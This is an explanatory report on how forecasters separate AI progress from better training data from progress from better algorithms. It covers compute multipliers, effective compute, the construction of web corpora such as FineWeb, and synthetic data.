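# Progress in AI training data and environments, and how to separate it from algorithmic progress in forecasts

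## Compute, data and algorithms: what forecasters mean by each

AI software progress is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train an AI system to a given level of ability. It comes from better training methods and better training data. AI forecasts usually start from this trend and the growth in computation used for training. By many estimates, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold each year.

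Forecasters mostly call the second trend "algorithmic progress", but it also includes data progress, which comes from better datasets, tasks, graders or environments. Algorithmic progress in the narrow sense comes from better architectures, optimizers and training methods. The rest of this report uses the narrow sense unless noted otherwise. Developers usually change both data and algorithms at once, so their effects are hard to separate, and the best direct measurements come from small models.

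### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, using a corpus of text that consists mostly of web pages. After every batch of predictions, a rule called the optimizer adjusts the parameters so that the correct tokens become more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole process. It is roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The training recipe is everything else about the run except the data: the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer, the starting values of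 the parameters, the schedule and the other settings.

Loss is the score for those predictions. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on that token; at one in two, the loss is 0.69. Developers average over many tokens, and lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove and the other two terms shrink as parameters (N) and tokens (D) increase. Loss depends on the text as well as on the model, which makes it awkward for studying data. Repetitive product pages are easier to predict than mathematics papers, and any fixed test text favours whichever training corpus resembles it. *Pretraining progress is mostly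 data*, which varied the training corpus on purpose, compares models by their scores on benchmark questions instead of by loss.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is the further training that gets it to do so. Developers may train the model on demonstrations that people have written. They may also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that such fine-tuning, which used to be cheap, typically cost less than 1% of the original training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra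 computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of post-training in which the model learns from its own scored attempts. It needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project; a task, such as repairing a bug; and a grader, such as a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The model tries many times, and training makes the steps of its successful attempts more likely. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the method as a way of producing data, in which the developer uses compute to generate and grade attempts until it finds good ones, then trains the model to predict them. On that description,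 an environment supplies data for post-training as a corpus does for pretraining, which is why better environments count as data progress.

### The compute multiplier and effective compute

Suppose training a model to a certain test score took 100 units of compute, and after some improvement it takes 25. The compute multiplier is 100/25, or 4. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier gained since a chosen reference date, so a developer who now uses 25 units has 100 units of effective compute.

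Developers seldom use the saving to train with less compute. A developer that still uses 100 units gets a model that would have needed 400 under the old methods, and one that triples its compute to 300 units has 1,200 units of effective compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a multiplier of 2 that cuts the cost of a 40% score on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million. He argues that companies respond by spending more, because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

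Money is a risky unit here because a dollar figure also includes gains from hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a company that buys more chips, sees the share of their capacity it uses drop from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60% through clever engineering. Recording both a 1.5× multiplier for the engineering and the full growth in chips counts the same gain twice. Counting the operations that a training run performs avoids this, since the restored efficiency then shows up as more compute.

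Davidson and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure that compares the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one without the improvement and one with it. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute that the old method would have needed to match the second model's higher performance. The multiplier, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, is C′/C.

This procedure holds compute equal and measures how much the old method would need to catch up, whereas the example of 100 and 25 units held performance equal and measured how much compute the new method saves. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often conflate the two, though they can give different answers. Suppose the new method needs 25 units to match the old method's score at 100 units, but with 100 units it produces a model that the old method would need 1,000 units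 to match. The multiplier is then 4 if performance is held equal and 10 if compute is. The two multipliers differ in this way whenever an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning worth more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) matches the old one with C.

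A multiplier also depends on the test and the score required. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human demonstrations and preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimated a multiplier above 3,900 for following instructions but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. In image recognition, where *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used effective compute to show compute growth and efficiency gains on one graph, a different target accuracy can change the estimated halving time of the required compute by a factor of ten. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats effective compute as a relative metric that is harder to measure than training compute and meaningful only for a specified performance measure.

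Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, also fits the concept poorly. In the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho considers a developer whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation may let that developer reproduce the resulting model's abilities with much less compute, but using another 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation would not take the developer beyond them. Multiplying compute by the apparent efficiency gain would therefore predict a model that nobody can train this way. The usual accounting also makes the gain look larger by leaving out the compute that went into the stronger model.

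### What remains after compute

Forecasters can measure training compute fairly directly, from a model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. They have no comparable measure of how good its methods or data were. So they estimate how much of the improvement in performance is explained by growth in compute, and give the rest a label such as "algorithmic progress". Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that measured labour and capital don't explain, and they have long argued about what it consists of.

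The formulas of Ho and colleagues show how data gets into the remainder. They gathered results for 231 language models and fitted the loss formula above, replacing N and D with the effective quantities N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and the constants α′ and β′ are the rates of progress. The formula's only inputs are model size, token count and year of publication. If developers in 2022 filtered their web pages better than developers in 2018 did, their models reach a lower loss for the same N and D, and the fit attributes the difference to the year, just as it would for a better optimizer. Ho and colleagues list among their paper's limitations that they cannot tell better data from better use of data, and that their compute savings cover both.

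The quantity of data counts as scaling because, under C ≈ 6ND, doubling the number of training tokens doubles compute for a model of a given size. Only the quality of the tokens falls into the remainder. "Progress came from data" can therefore refer to either scaling or the remainder. Epoch AI's summary of this research, *algorithmic progress in language models*, groups "increased compute and training data" together as scaling.

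*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reaches a similar remainder by another method. It places models on a common capability scale, where scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. It estimates the slope by comparing models from the same family, which share algorithms and data. It then attributes any difference in capability between families at equal compute to "algorithmic quality", so a family with an ordinary architecture and excellent training data would score well on that measure.

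Other work uses "algorithmic progress" more narrowly. Gundlach and colleagues count architectures, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and the balance between parameters and tokens as algorithms. They left better data selection out of their totals because they judged the published estimate they found, a gain of up to 3×, too uncertain. Their figure therefore covers different things from that of Ho and colleagues, and a forecaster who compares the two has to allow for the difference. Usage has begun to shift. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which tracks these gains, names data quality as one of their sources, and Anson Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that he personally considers the older term, "algorithmic progress", "probably a bit of a misnomer".

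### Millidge's third term

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that forecasters model progress with three terms, compute, algorithms and data, instead of compute and everything else. Millidge claimed that much, though not all, of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress, and that calling it algorithmic misrepresents what has driven the field since about 2022. The error persists because almost nobody releases a model trained with current compute on a corpus from several years ago, so gains from better data are mistaken for gains from scale or research ideas.

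Millidge argued mainly from experience in the field, citing company spending and the Qwen3 models as further evidence. Millidge also suggested testing the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new corpora with equal compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* later reported a small experiment of that kind. In the same Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows of for the view that most of the gain comes from data, but is not fully convinced that the numbers add up.

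With three terms, effective compute is training compute times a data multiplier times an algorithm multiplier. If the new corpus alone brings the earlier task from 100 units down to 40, and the new recipe then brings it to 25, the multipliers are 2.5 for data and 1.6 for algorithms, and 2.5 × 1.6 = 4.

That arithmetic assumes the two gains are independent. Suppose the new recipe is tried first, on the old corpus, and cuts the requirement from 100 to 50. The recipe now gets a multiplier of 2 and the corpus is left with 2, although the improvements themselves haven't changed. Millidge's own examples raise the same difficulty. Millidge includes reinforcement learning against automatic graders in a short list of truly algorithmic advances, but notes that it depends heavily on the datasets behind it.

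*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on Millidge for its data category, uses five categories instead of three. It has separate categories for techniques that make long inputs practical, engineering specific to a hardware setup, and changes such as learning from human preferences that hardly register as efficiency gains. The three-way split is more convenient for a forecast measured in training compute, as long as the forecaster remembers that some important changes fit none of the three categories.

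### Why the split matters

A forecaster who knows only that the total multiplier is 4 a year will project 64 over three years. But if data contributes a factor of 2.5 to that yearly multiplier and data progress stops, the remaining factor of 1.6 a year gives only about 4 over three years.

There are several reasons to expect progress in data and progress in algorithms to follow different trends. Better data requires source material, human experts and working environments, while better algorithms require research ideas and compute to test them. Expert demonstrations have to be bought skill by skill, from an industry that *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes as earning billions of dollars a year, whereas a better optimizer can be used in every later training run. Filtering draws on what *pretraining progress is mostly data* calls a "finite stock" of web text, while Gundlach and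 colleagues find that the largest algorithmic gains keep growing only if training compute does. Data may also spread more easily between companies. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that a rival can train on a public model's answers but cannot infer its training settings from them. Automating AI research may also affect data and algorithms differently. Automated researchers could test data changes quickly, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects data quality to become harder to improve once it passes what human experts can supply.

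To use the split, a forecaster first has to decide which improvements count as data and which as algorithms. The next step is to fill in these categories by listing how datasets and environments have changed since about 2015. The forecaster can then measure the total gain, divide it between data and algorithms, and test whether that division holds in larger training runs and in post-training. The last step is to project each part forward at its own rate.

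## Deciding whether an improvement counts as data or algorithm

Suppose a new model matches last year's best with a quarter of the compute, and its developer changed both the corpus and the training recipe. To find out which change produced the saving, another team can train on the new corpus with an old recipe. If most of the saving appears, it counts as data progress. If it appears when the team uses the new recipe on an old corpus, it counts as algorithmic progress. Some savings appear only when the team combines the new corpus with the new recipe, and a forecaster should record those as joint. The same test works for post-training, with environments, tasks and graders in place of the corpus.

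If the gains from a new corpus and a new recipe are independent, the multiplier from both together (m_DA) equals the multiplier from the corpus alone (m_D) times the multiplier from the recipe alone (m_A), so m_DA = m_D × m_A. For example, if the corpus alone gives 1.5, the recipe alone gives 2 and the two together give 6, independent gains explain a factor of 3, and the remaining factor of 2 is joint. The joint factor can be below 1 when the corpus and the recipe partly fix the same weakness. In pretraining, the joint effect seems to be small. In a test of this kind on small models, *pretraining progress is mostly data* found that one effect for the corpus plus one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as any joint effect.

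Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used the data half of the test to build FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens of web text. At each step they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters that were identical apart from the data. For each version of the corpus, they trained two models on different random samples, with different starting values, and averaged the scores, which made them less likely to mistake a lucky sample for a better corpus.

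The old recipe should be a complete one that worked in its day. Removing one part from a modern recipe gives a misleading answer, because developers chose the parts to work together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, undoing one modern component at a time did more damage than going back to the whole older recipe.

Outsiders can run the test only on data they can get. Developers often keep their methods for preparing a corpus secret, and Penedo and colleagues point out that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters are public, were released without their pretraining data. For the leading companies' models, a forecaster usually has to classify an improvement by comparing it to a similar public case.

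### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, divides data into quantity, quality and coverage, and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley. More quantity means more data of a kind the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia text or more coding environments of the same difficulty. Higher quality means data that teaches the same skills at a higher average level, which a developer can get by adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems or by deleting bad text. Wider coverage means adding knowledge or skills that the existing data lacks. Davidson's example is a recording of an expert building a financial model in Excel, when the earlier data contained only finished models.

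Increases in data quantity mostly count as scaling, so data progress consists mainly of improvements in quality and coverage. The exception is when a developer has run out of suitable text and would otherwise have to repeat it. New text of the same kind is then worth more than the compute used to train on it, and counts as data progress. A change in quantity can also be algorithmic progress. In 2022 developers learned from the "Chinchilla" results to train smaller models on more tokens for the same compute. Any team can apply that rule to a corpus it already has, so the gain is algorithmic.

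Improving the quality of a corpus often means keeping less text. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier, a small model trained to sort pages, scores as educational. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a rival corpus, keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. The better threshold depends on how much text the training run needs.

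Benchmarks can miss differences in what a corpus covers, because each benchmark measures only the skills it tests. The Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources, includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, models trained on The Pile did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, a 2019 corpus of pages linked from Reddit. This is probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents and code helped little with those. A coding benchmark might have ranked the two corpora differently.

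The three kinds of data also have different limits. Filtering can raise a collection's average quality only towards that of its best text. Coverage can even shrink. Davidson expects that once AI systems invent new research techniques, existing human writing will cover less of what later models need to know.

### Spending on data and research on data

Improvements that count as data progress can take different resources to produce. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguished spending on human experts who write or label data from research into which data to use and how to process it. Greenblatt thinks very little of the improvement in pretraining corpora since 2019 came from paying experts, and most came from research and tedious filtering work. The web has also grown, but Greenblatt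 expects that to matter less than better scraping and curation. On this view, the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb is "better described as an algorithmic improvement", because researchers can study it with some GPUs and no expert data.

FineWeb's history fits that description. Penedo and colleagues took their text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and commissioned nothing new. They used about 80,000 hours of GPU time to train more than 70 models and find out how best to process the pages. They had assumed that removing duplicate pages across all the snapshots would help, but it barely did. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text left after this step was worse than the 90% they had removed. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better, which they could not have learned by paying expert writers.

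Such research can take a lot of compute. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes eight trial runs for a language model trained partly on Japanese text. The runs tested different combinations of five changes to the corpus that might improve mathematics and coding but might also harm general ability. Each run trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 210 billion further tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the eight runs took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-3. Trying every combination would have needed 32 runs. With only eight, the design can't cleanly separate the effect of one change from the joint effect of two others.

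FineWeb is therefore data progress by the test and a product of research by Greenblatt's distinction. A forecaster can use both labels, counting FineWeb in the data multiplier when measuring past gains and tracking researchers and compute for experiments when projecting further gains of the same kind.

The balance between spending and research is more disputed in post-training. Patel argued that recent models owe much to an industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, that turns expert judgment into demonstrations and environments. Greenblatt replied that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use AI systems to build them. Greenblatt also estimated that companies spend roughly 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. The analogy shows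 that an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But forecasters need to know whether increases in that input drove growth, and the analogy doesn't show that they did.

### Hard cases

The table applies the test to improvements that people classify in different ways.

| Improvement | What another team needs to get the gain | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| Learned quality filter | The filtered corpus | Data |
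| Synthetic data | The generated text | Data, noting the compute used to generate it |
| Distillation | The stronger model's answers, or its full probabilities and code to learn from them | Data for answers; joint for probabilities |
| Tokenizer | The program that splits text into tokens | Algorithm |
| Repeating data | A training method that tolerates more passes over the old corpus | Algorithm |
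| Data mixture and order | New proportions, and sometimes a matching schedule | Data for proportions alone; joint if the schedule matters |
| Self-play | The training code and the existing rules of the game | Algorithm |
| Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards | The method, the tasks and the graders | Joint when first introduced; later changes separately |

People disagree about how to classify filtered and synthetic data because algorithms produce both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from pages rated by a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and one commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* joked that the corpus "was algorithmically filtered". Another commenter would count synthetic data as algorithmic, since better algorithms write better text. Both are right about where the data came from. But another team can download the finished text and train on it with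 an old recipe, without knowing how it was made, so by the test the gain is data progress.

*Microfitting* (2026) applies the same logic to synthetic data. Its system generates questions and answers about a document, then uses them to train a small add-on to a model. To compare an old and a new method of generating questions, the system trains separate add-ons for the same documents with the same training configuration and tests them on the same unseen questions. It adopts the new method only if the scores improve. Because the training configuration is fixed, any reliable improvement must come from the generated data.

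Distillation counts as data when the smaller model trains on text from the stronger one, but the resulting multiplier can be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of its training compute. The multiplier is more than 30 if BERT already exists, but a developer who had to train BERT first would have used 103% of the original compute. The smaller model also benefits from whatever improved the stronger one, including a better architecture, so a forecaster who counts both models' gains may count the same progress twice.

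Tokenizers matter less than the debate over how to classify them suggests. Developers usually release a corpus as plain text, so the tokenizer comes with the training code. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a comparison in which a recent tokenizer compressed text at most 15% better than GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer, and the gain probably came from building it on better text. *pretraining progress is mostly data* used GPT-2's tokenizer for every model, so its split between data and algorithms leaves out any gains from better tokenizers.

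A better way of repeating text is an algorithmic gain, because repetition doesn't change the corpus. But the need to repeat often comes from filtering. A heavily filtered corpus may be so small that a large model has to train on it dozens of times, and *pretraining progress is mostly data* warns that this tends to work worse than training on more text of lower average quality. If a strict filter helps only with a training method that tolerates that much repetition, the gain comes from the data and the algorithm together.

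The effect of changing the data mixture can also depend on the training schedule, so a result from one schedule doesn't establish the value of the data change. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), researchers mixed a little of an earlier training corpus into reinforcement learning on mathematics. When they kept the corpus's share constant at 0.5%, removing its three main code sources raised accuracy on coding problems from 16.51% to 18.65%. When they instead reduced the share steadily to zero, removing the same sources had little effect.

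Sometimes there is no gain to classify as data or algorithm. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on a fixed amount of data, choices such as the order of the data made no difference beyond the noise between runs. Doubling the examples for a single skill did make a measurable difference. The datasets were small, with 622 examples per stage, so the result may not apply to the order of a whole pretraining corpus.

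In self-play, a model learns from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, without human games and with the rules unchanged, so its gain counts as algorithmic. Its successor, AlphaZero, used one learning algorithm to master both chess and Go, so the gain came with the code even when the game changed. If the developers had published the recorded games and another team had trained an older program to imitate them, any gain from that would count as data. The same project can contribute to both the data and algorithm multipliers, depending on what it releases.

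Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is the clearest case of an improvement that is both data and algorithm. It needs tasks with automatic graders and training code that can learn from the scores. It also depends on the starting model, because a model that always fails produces no successful attempts to learn from. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that the method began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, and counts that as substantially a data breakthrough.

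Dividing a joint gain equally can mislead. If the method and the tasks each give nothing alone but give a factor of 10 together, an equal split credits each with a factor of about 3.2, although removing either one would lose the whole factor of 10. It is safer to list the joint gain separately from the data and algorithm gains. Later improvements are easier to separate once a developer has a working method and a set of tasks, because the developer can measure data improvements by running the old training code on new environments, and algorithmic improvements by running new training code on the old environments.

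### "Data-augmenting" progress

Some of the literature uses a term that sounds like data progress and means something else. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided algorithmic progress into a compute-augmenting part, which makes better use of operations, and a data-augmenting part, which makes better use of training examples. They studied programs that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, and defined a model's effective data, on a logarithmic scale, as

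β₂ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(number of training images).

The formula describes the training set only by its size. The coefficient β_year measures how much more models learn from the same number of images as the years pass. If a new method learns from one million images what an older method learned from two million, the new method is data-augmenting, but it counts as an algorithm under the test because the gain comes with the code. If someone corrects the labels on the million images and the older method's results improve, that is data progress.

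Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic progress in vision expanded effective compute by about 101% a year and effective data by about 38%, with a 95% interval of −47% to 134% for data. They concluded that this progress was mostly compute-augmenting. That conclusion doesn't show that better datasets contributed little, because their fit would attribute any gain from better photographs or labels to the year.

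Ho and colleagues' language-model formula has the same ambiguity. They found that most progress came from greater "data efficiency" rather than better use of parameters. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that this was consistent with data quality driving the gains, but only weak evidence for it. The estimates were very uncertain, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

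### When the label matters

A skeptic may object that the gain is real whether we call it data or algorithm. A company that keeps finding skills its models lack, building environments for those skills and training on them will get more capable models.

The objection is correct for a forecast in which data and algorithms both keep improving at their current pace. If data contributes a factor of d each year and algorithms a factor of a, the gain after t years is (d × a)^t, which depends only on the product. The label matters when the forecaster projects d and a differently. With the earlier factors of 2.5 for data and 1.6 for algorithms, the three-year gain is 64 if both trends continue and about 4 if data progress stops. If the data factor includes a filtering technique worth a factor of 1.25 a year that a colleague would call algorithmic, the colleague's factors are 2 and 2. The three-year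 gain is then still 64 if both trends continue, but 8 if data progress stops.

Millidge's own use of the label depends on such a difference. Millidge moved slightly towards expecting advanced AI later, reasoning that covering human skills one by one with expert demonstrations and hand-built environments would be slow and very expensive. This supports projecting purchased coverage separately, but it has little bearing on filters. A forecaster who expects automated researchers to improve filters as fast as optimizers can project those two together and still give expert demonstrations a separate rate.

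## How training datasets have changed since 2015

In 2015 the standard dataset for training AI models to recognise images was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues first published in 2009. They paid online workers to check which object each photograph showed. The version that most researchers used had about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, and anyone who wanted a larger one had to pay for more labels. LAION, a German non-profit, avoided that cost by using the captions that web pages already had for their images. Its 2022 dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Many captions have little to do with the picture, so LAION scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, and dropped the poor matches.

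Text corpora changed in much the same way. People chose the material for the early ones, while software now selects most training text from the web.

### From OpenWebText to the corpora of 2026

Pretraining a language model requires no labels, but developers have to choose which text to use. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) traces this choice back to the first GPT and BERT, which were trained on collections such as books and Wikipedia. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. OpenAI did not release this corpus, and outsiders rebuilt it as OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens. Reddit's votes provided a ready-made quality filter, but relying on them limited the corpus to pages that Reddit users had shared.

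Google researchers built C4 at about the same time, starting from a whole snapshot of Common Crawl and cleaning it with simple rules. One rule kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and another dropped any page with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts C4 at 160 billion tokens, while *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 360 billion, so reported corpus sizes are only a rough guide.

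Many researchers still thought web text was inferior to curated text. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, took only about 18% of its roughly 340 billion tokens from general web pages. RefinedWeb challenged that view in 2023. It contained 5 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl, 600 billion of which were released, and used no curated sources. At equal compute, models trained on it outperformed public models trained on The Pile. The result also mattered for quantity, because curated sources are small. By the Chinchilla rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times more than the largest public English datasets then had.

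FineWeb followed in 2024 with 15 trillion tokens, enough by the same rule for a model of more than 500 billion parameters. It has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). In 2025, Wang and colleagues created Ultra-FineWeb by filtering FineWeb and a Chinese counterpart down to about 1 trillion English and 120 billion Chinese tokens.

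FineWeb has more than 1,600 times as many tokens as OpenWebText. Most of that growth counts as scaling rather than data progress, which comes from how developers chose the tokens.

The open corpora of 2026 mostly combine earlier ones. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open-source project, merged 152 public datasets into a pool of 25.25 trillion tokens, most of which came from a handful of labs. The data mix for *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run that outsiders can audit in full, has about 450 billion tokens and relies on the filtering that other teams did for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two filtered web corpora from 2024. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about 2 trillion tokens even though it is limited to text that is uncopyrighted or permissively licensed. Commercial developers reuse public data too. *A.X K2 Technical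 Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus as a main source of its English web text. Because developers reuse so much data, a better filter at one lab can soon improve many other developers' models.

### How developers turn web pages into a corpus

FineWeb is the best case for following the process, because Penedo and colleagues measured the effect of each step.

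The FineWeb team began by extracting text from Common Crawl, which stores each page both as the original HTML and as ready-made plain text. The plain text is full of menus and other boilerplate, so the team ran an extraction program called trafilatura on the HTML instead. Models trained on 28 billion tokens of the result scored clearly higher than models trained on the ready-made text. The team then dropped adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that failed basic checks for repetition and quality. That left about 36 trillion tokens and raised scores again. Penedo and colleagues used a similar sequence for RefinedWeb, where 48% of Common Crawl's documents remained after the language check and 23% after the quality rules.

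Next came duplicates, such as mirrored sites and pages that differ only in a name or a date. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and condenses them into 112 numbers. The chance that two pages agree on any one of these numbers equals their similarity s, the share of all their distinct runs that both pages contain. The program divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight and counts two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

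1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is about 77% for pages with a similarity of 0.75 but only 5% at 0.5.

Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, were disappointed with the results of removing duplicates across all snapshots at once, which cut the text from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on these performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and they think removing copies can do harm when a page has fewer than about a hundred.

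At this point the older and smaller C4 still gave better results on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible ending for a short passage, so the FineWeb team tried C4's rules separately. The punctuation rule was the most helpful single rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules together helped more and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted those. To find new rules, it compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, found 16 candidates, and kept three. These remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%, and the resulting dataset became FineWeb.

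Rules of this kind catch broken pages but not empty explanations, so FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier to select pages for educational quality. To produce the classifier's training examples, a language model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. It was instructed to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of GPU time, and keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed more than 90% of the tokens. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb. On the science questions of ARC, the scores were 57% and 46%.

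The average gain across all benchmarks was smaller, about 2%. The classifier also shifted the corpus toward education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers and worse at predicting ordinary web pages and forum posts. "Quality" in such a filter partly means resemblance to school material, and many benchmarks test that same material.

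For Ultra-FineWeb, Wang and colleagues focused on the classifier's training examples, keeping only the kinds that improved a model in a trial. They also used a much simpler classifier, which can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs, without GPUs. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each of three corpora. The average score on nine English benchmarks was 42.3 for FineWeb, 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 for Ultra-FineWeb.

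Developers also have to decide how often to train a model on each kind of text. OPEN-1B draws on all its sources at the same rate. Marin's team first removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, along with documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. It sorted the rest into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality, and trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures. It then used a regression on the results to predict which proportions would give the best benchmark scores. Held notes that low-quality text can be useful, because much of the text models are given in use is messy.

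Many developers save their best text for the last part of pretraining, when the optimizer makes smaller and smaller adjustments. A few billion high-quality tokens would be a tiny share of the data if mixed evenly into trillions, but they can be a large share of the data used at the end. Wang and colleagues used this stage to test new datasets. They took a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, 30% of them from the candidate dataset. This took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 to train a new model on 100 billion tokens, and both methods showed similar trends in a comparison of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Very short runs from scratch are less reliable. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu scored higher after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb scored higher after 380 billion.

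Developers can also improve a corpus while a model is training on it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes starting training on the best corpus available, with a target size of about 20 trillion tokens, and later switching to an updated one. A forecaster can't assign the data behind such a model to a single year.

### Text that models write

In June 2023 Microsoft researchers introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code. They trained it on only about 7 billion tokens. Most were existing code and discussion of code that a classifier had selected for educational value, and about 1 billion were textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and beat many much larger models. Later Phi models applied the approach to general knowledge and reasoning, and phi-4, released at the end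 of 2024, used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

Critics suspected that the synthetic lessons used to train Phi models were preparation for the benchmarks. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Phi models were among those that did worse on the new problems than on the originals, as one would expect if familiarity with the test had raised their original scores.

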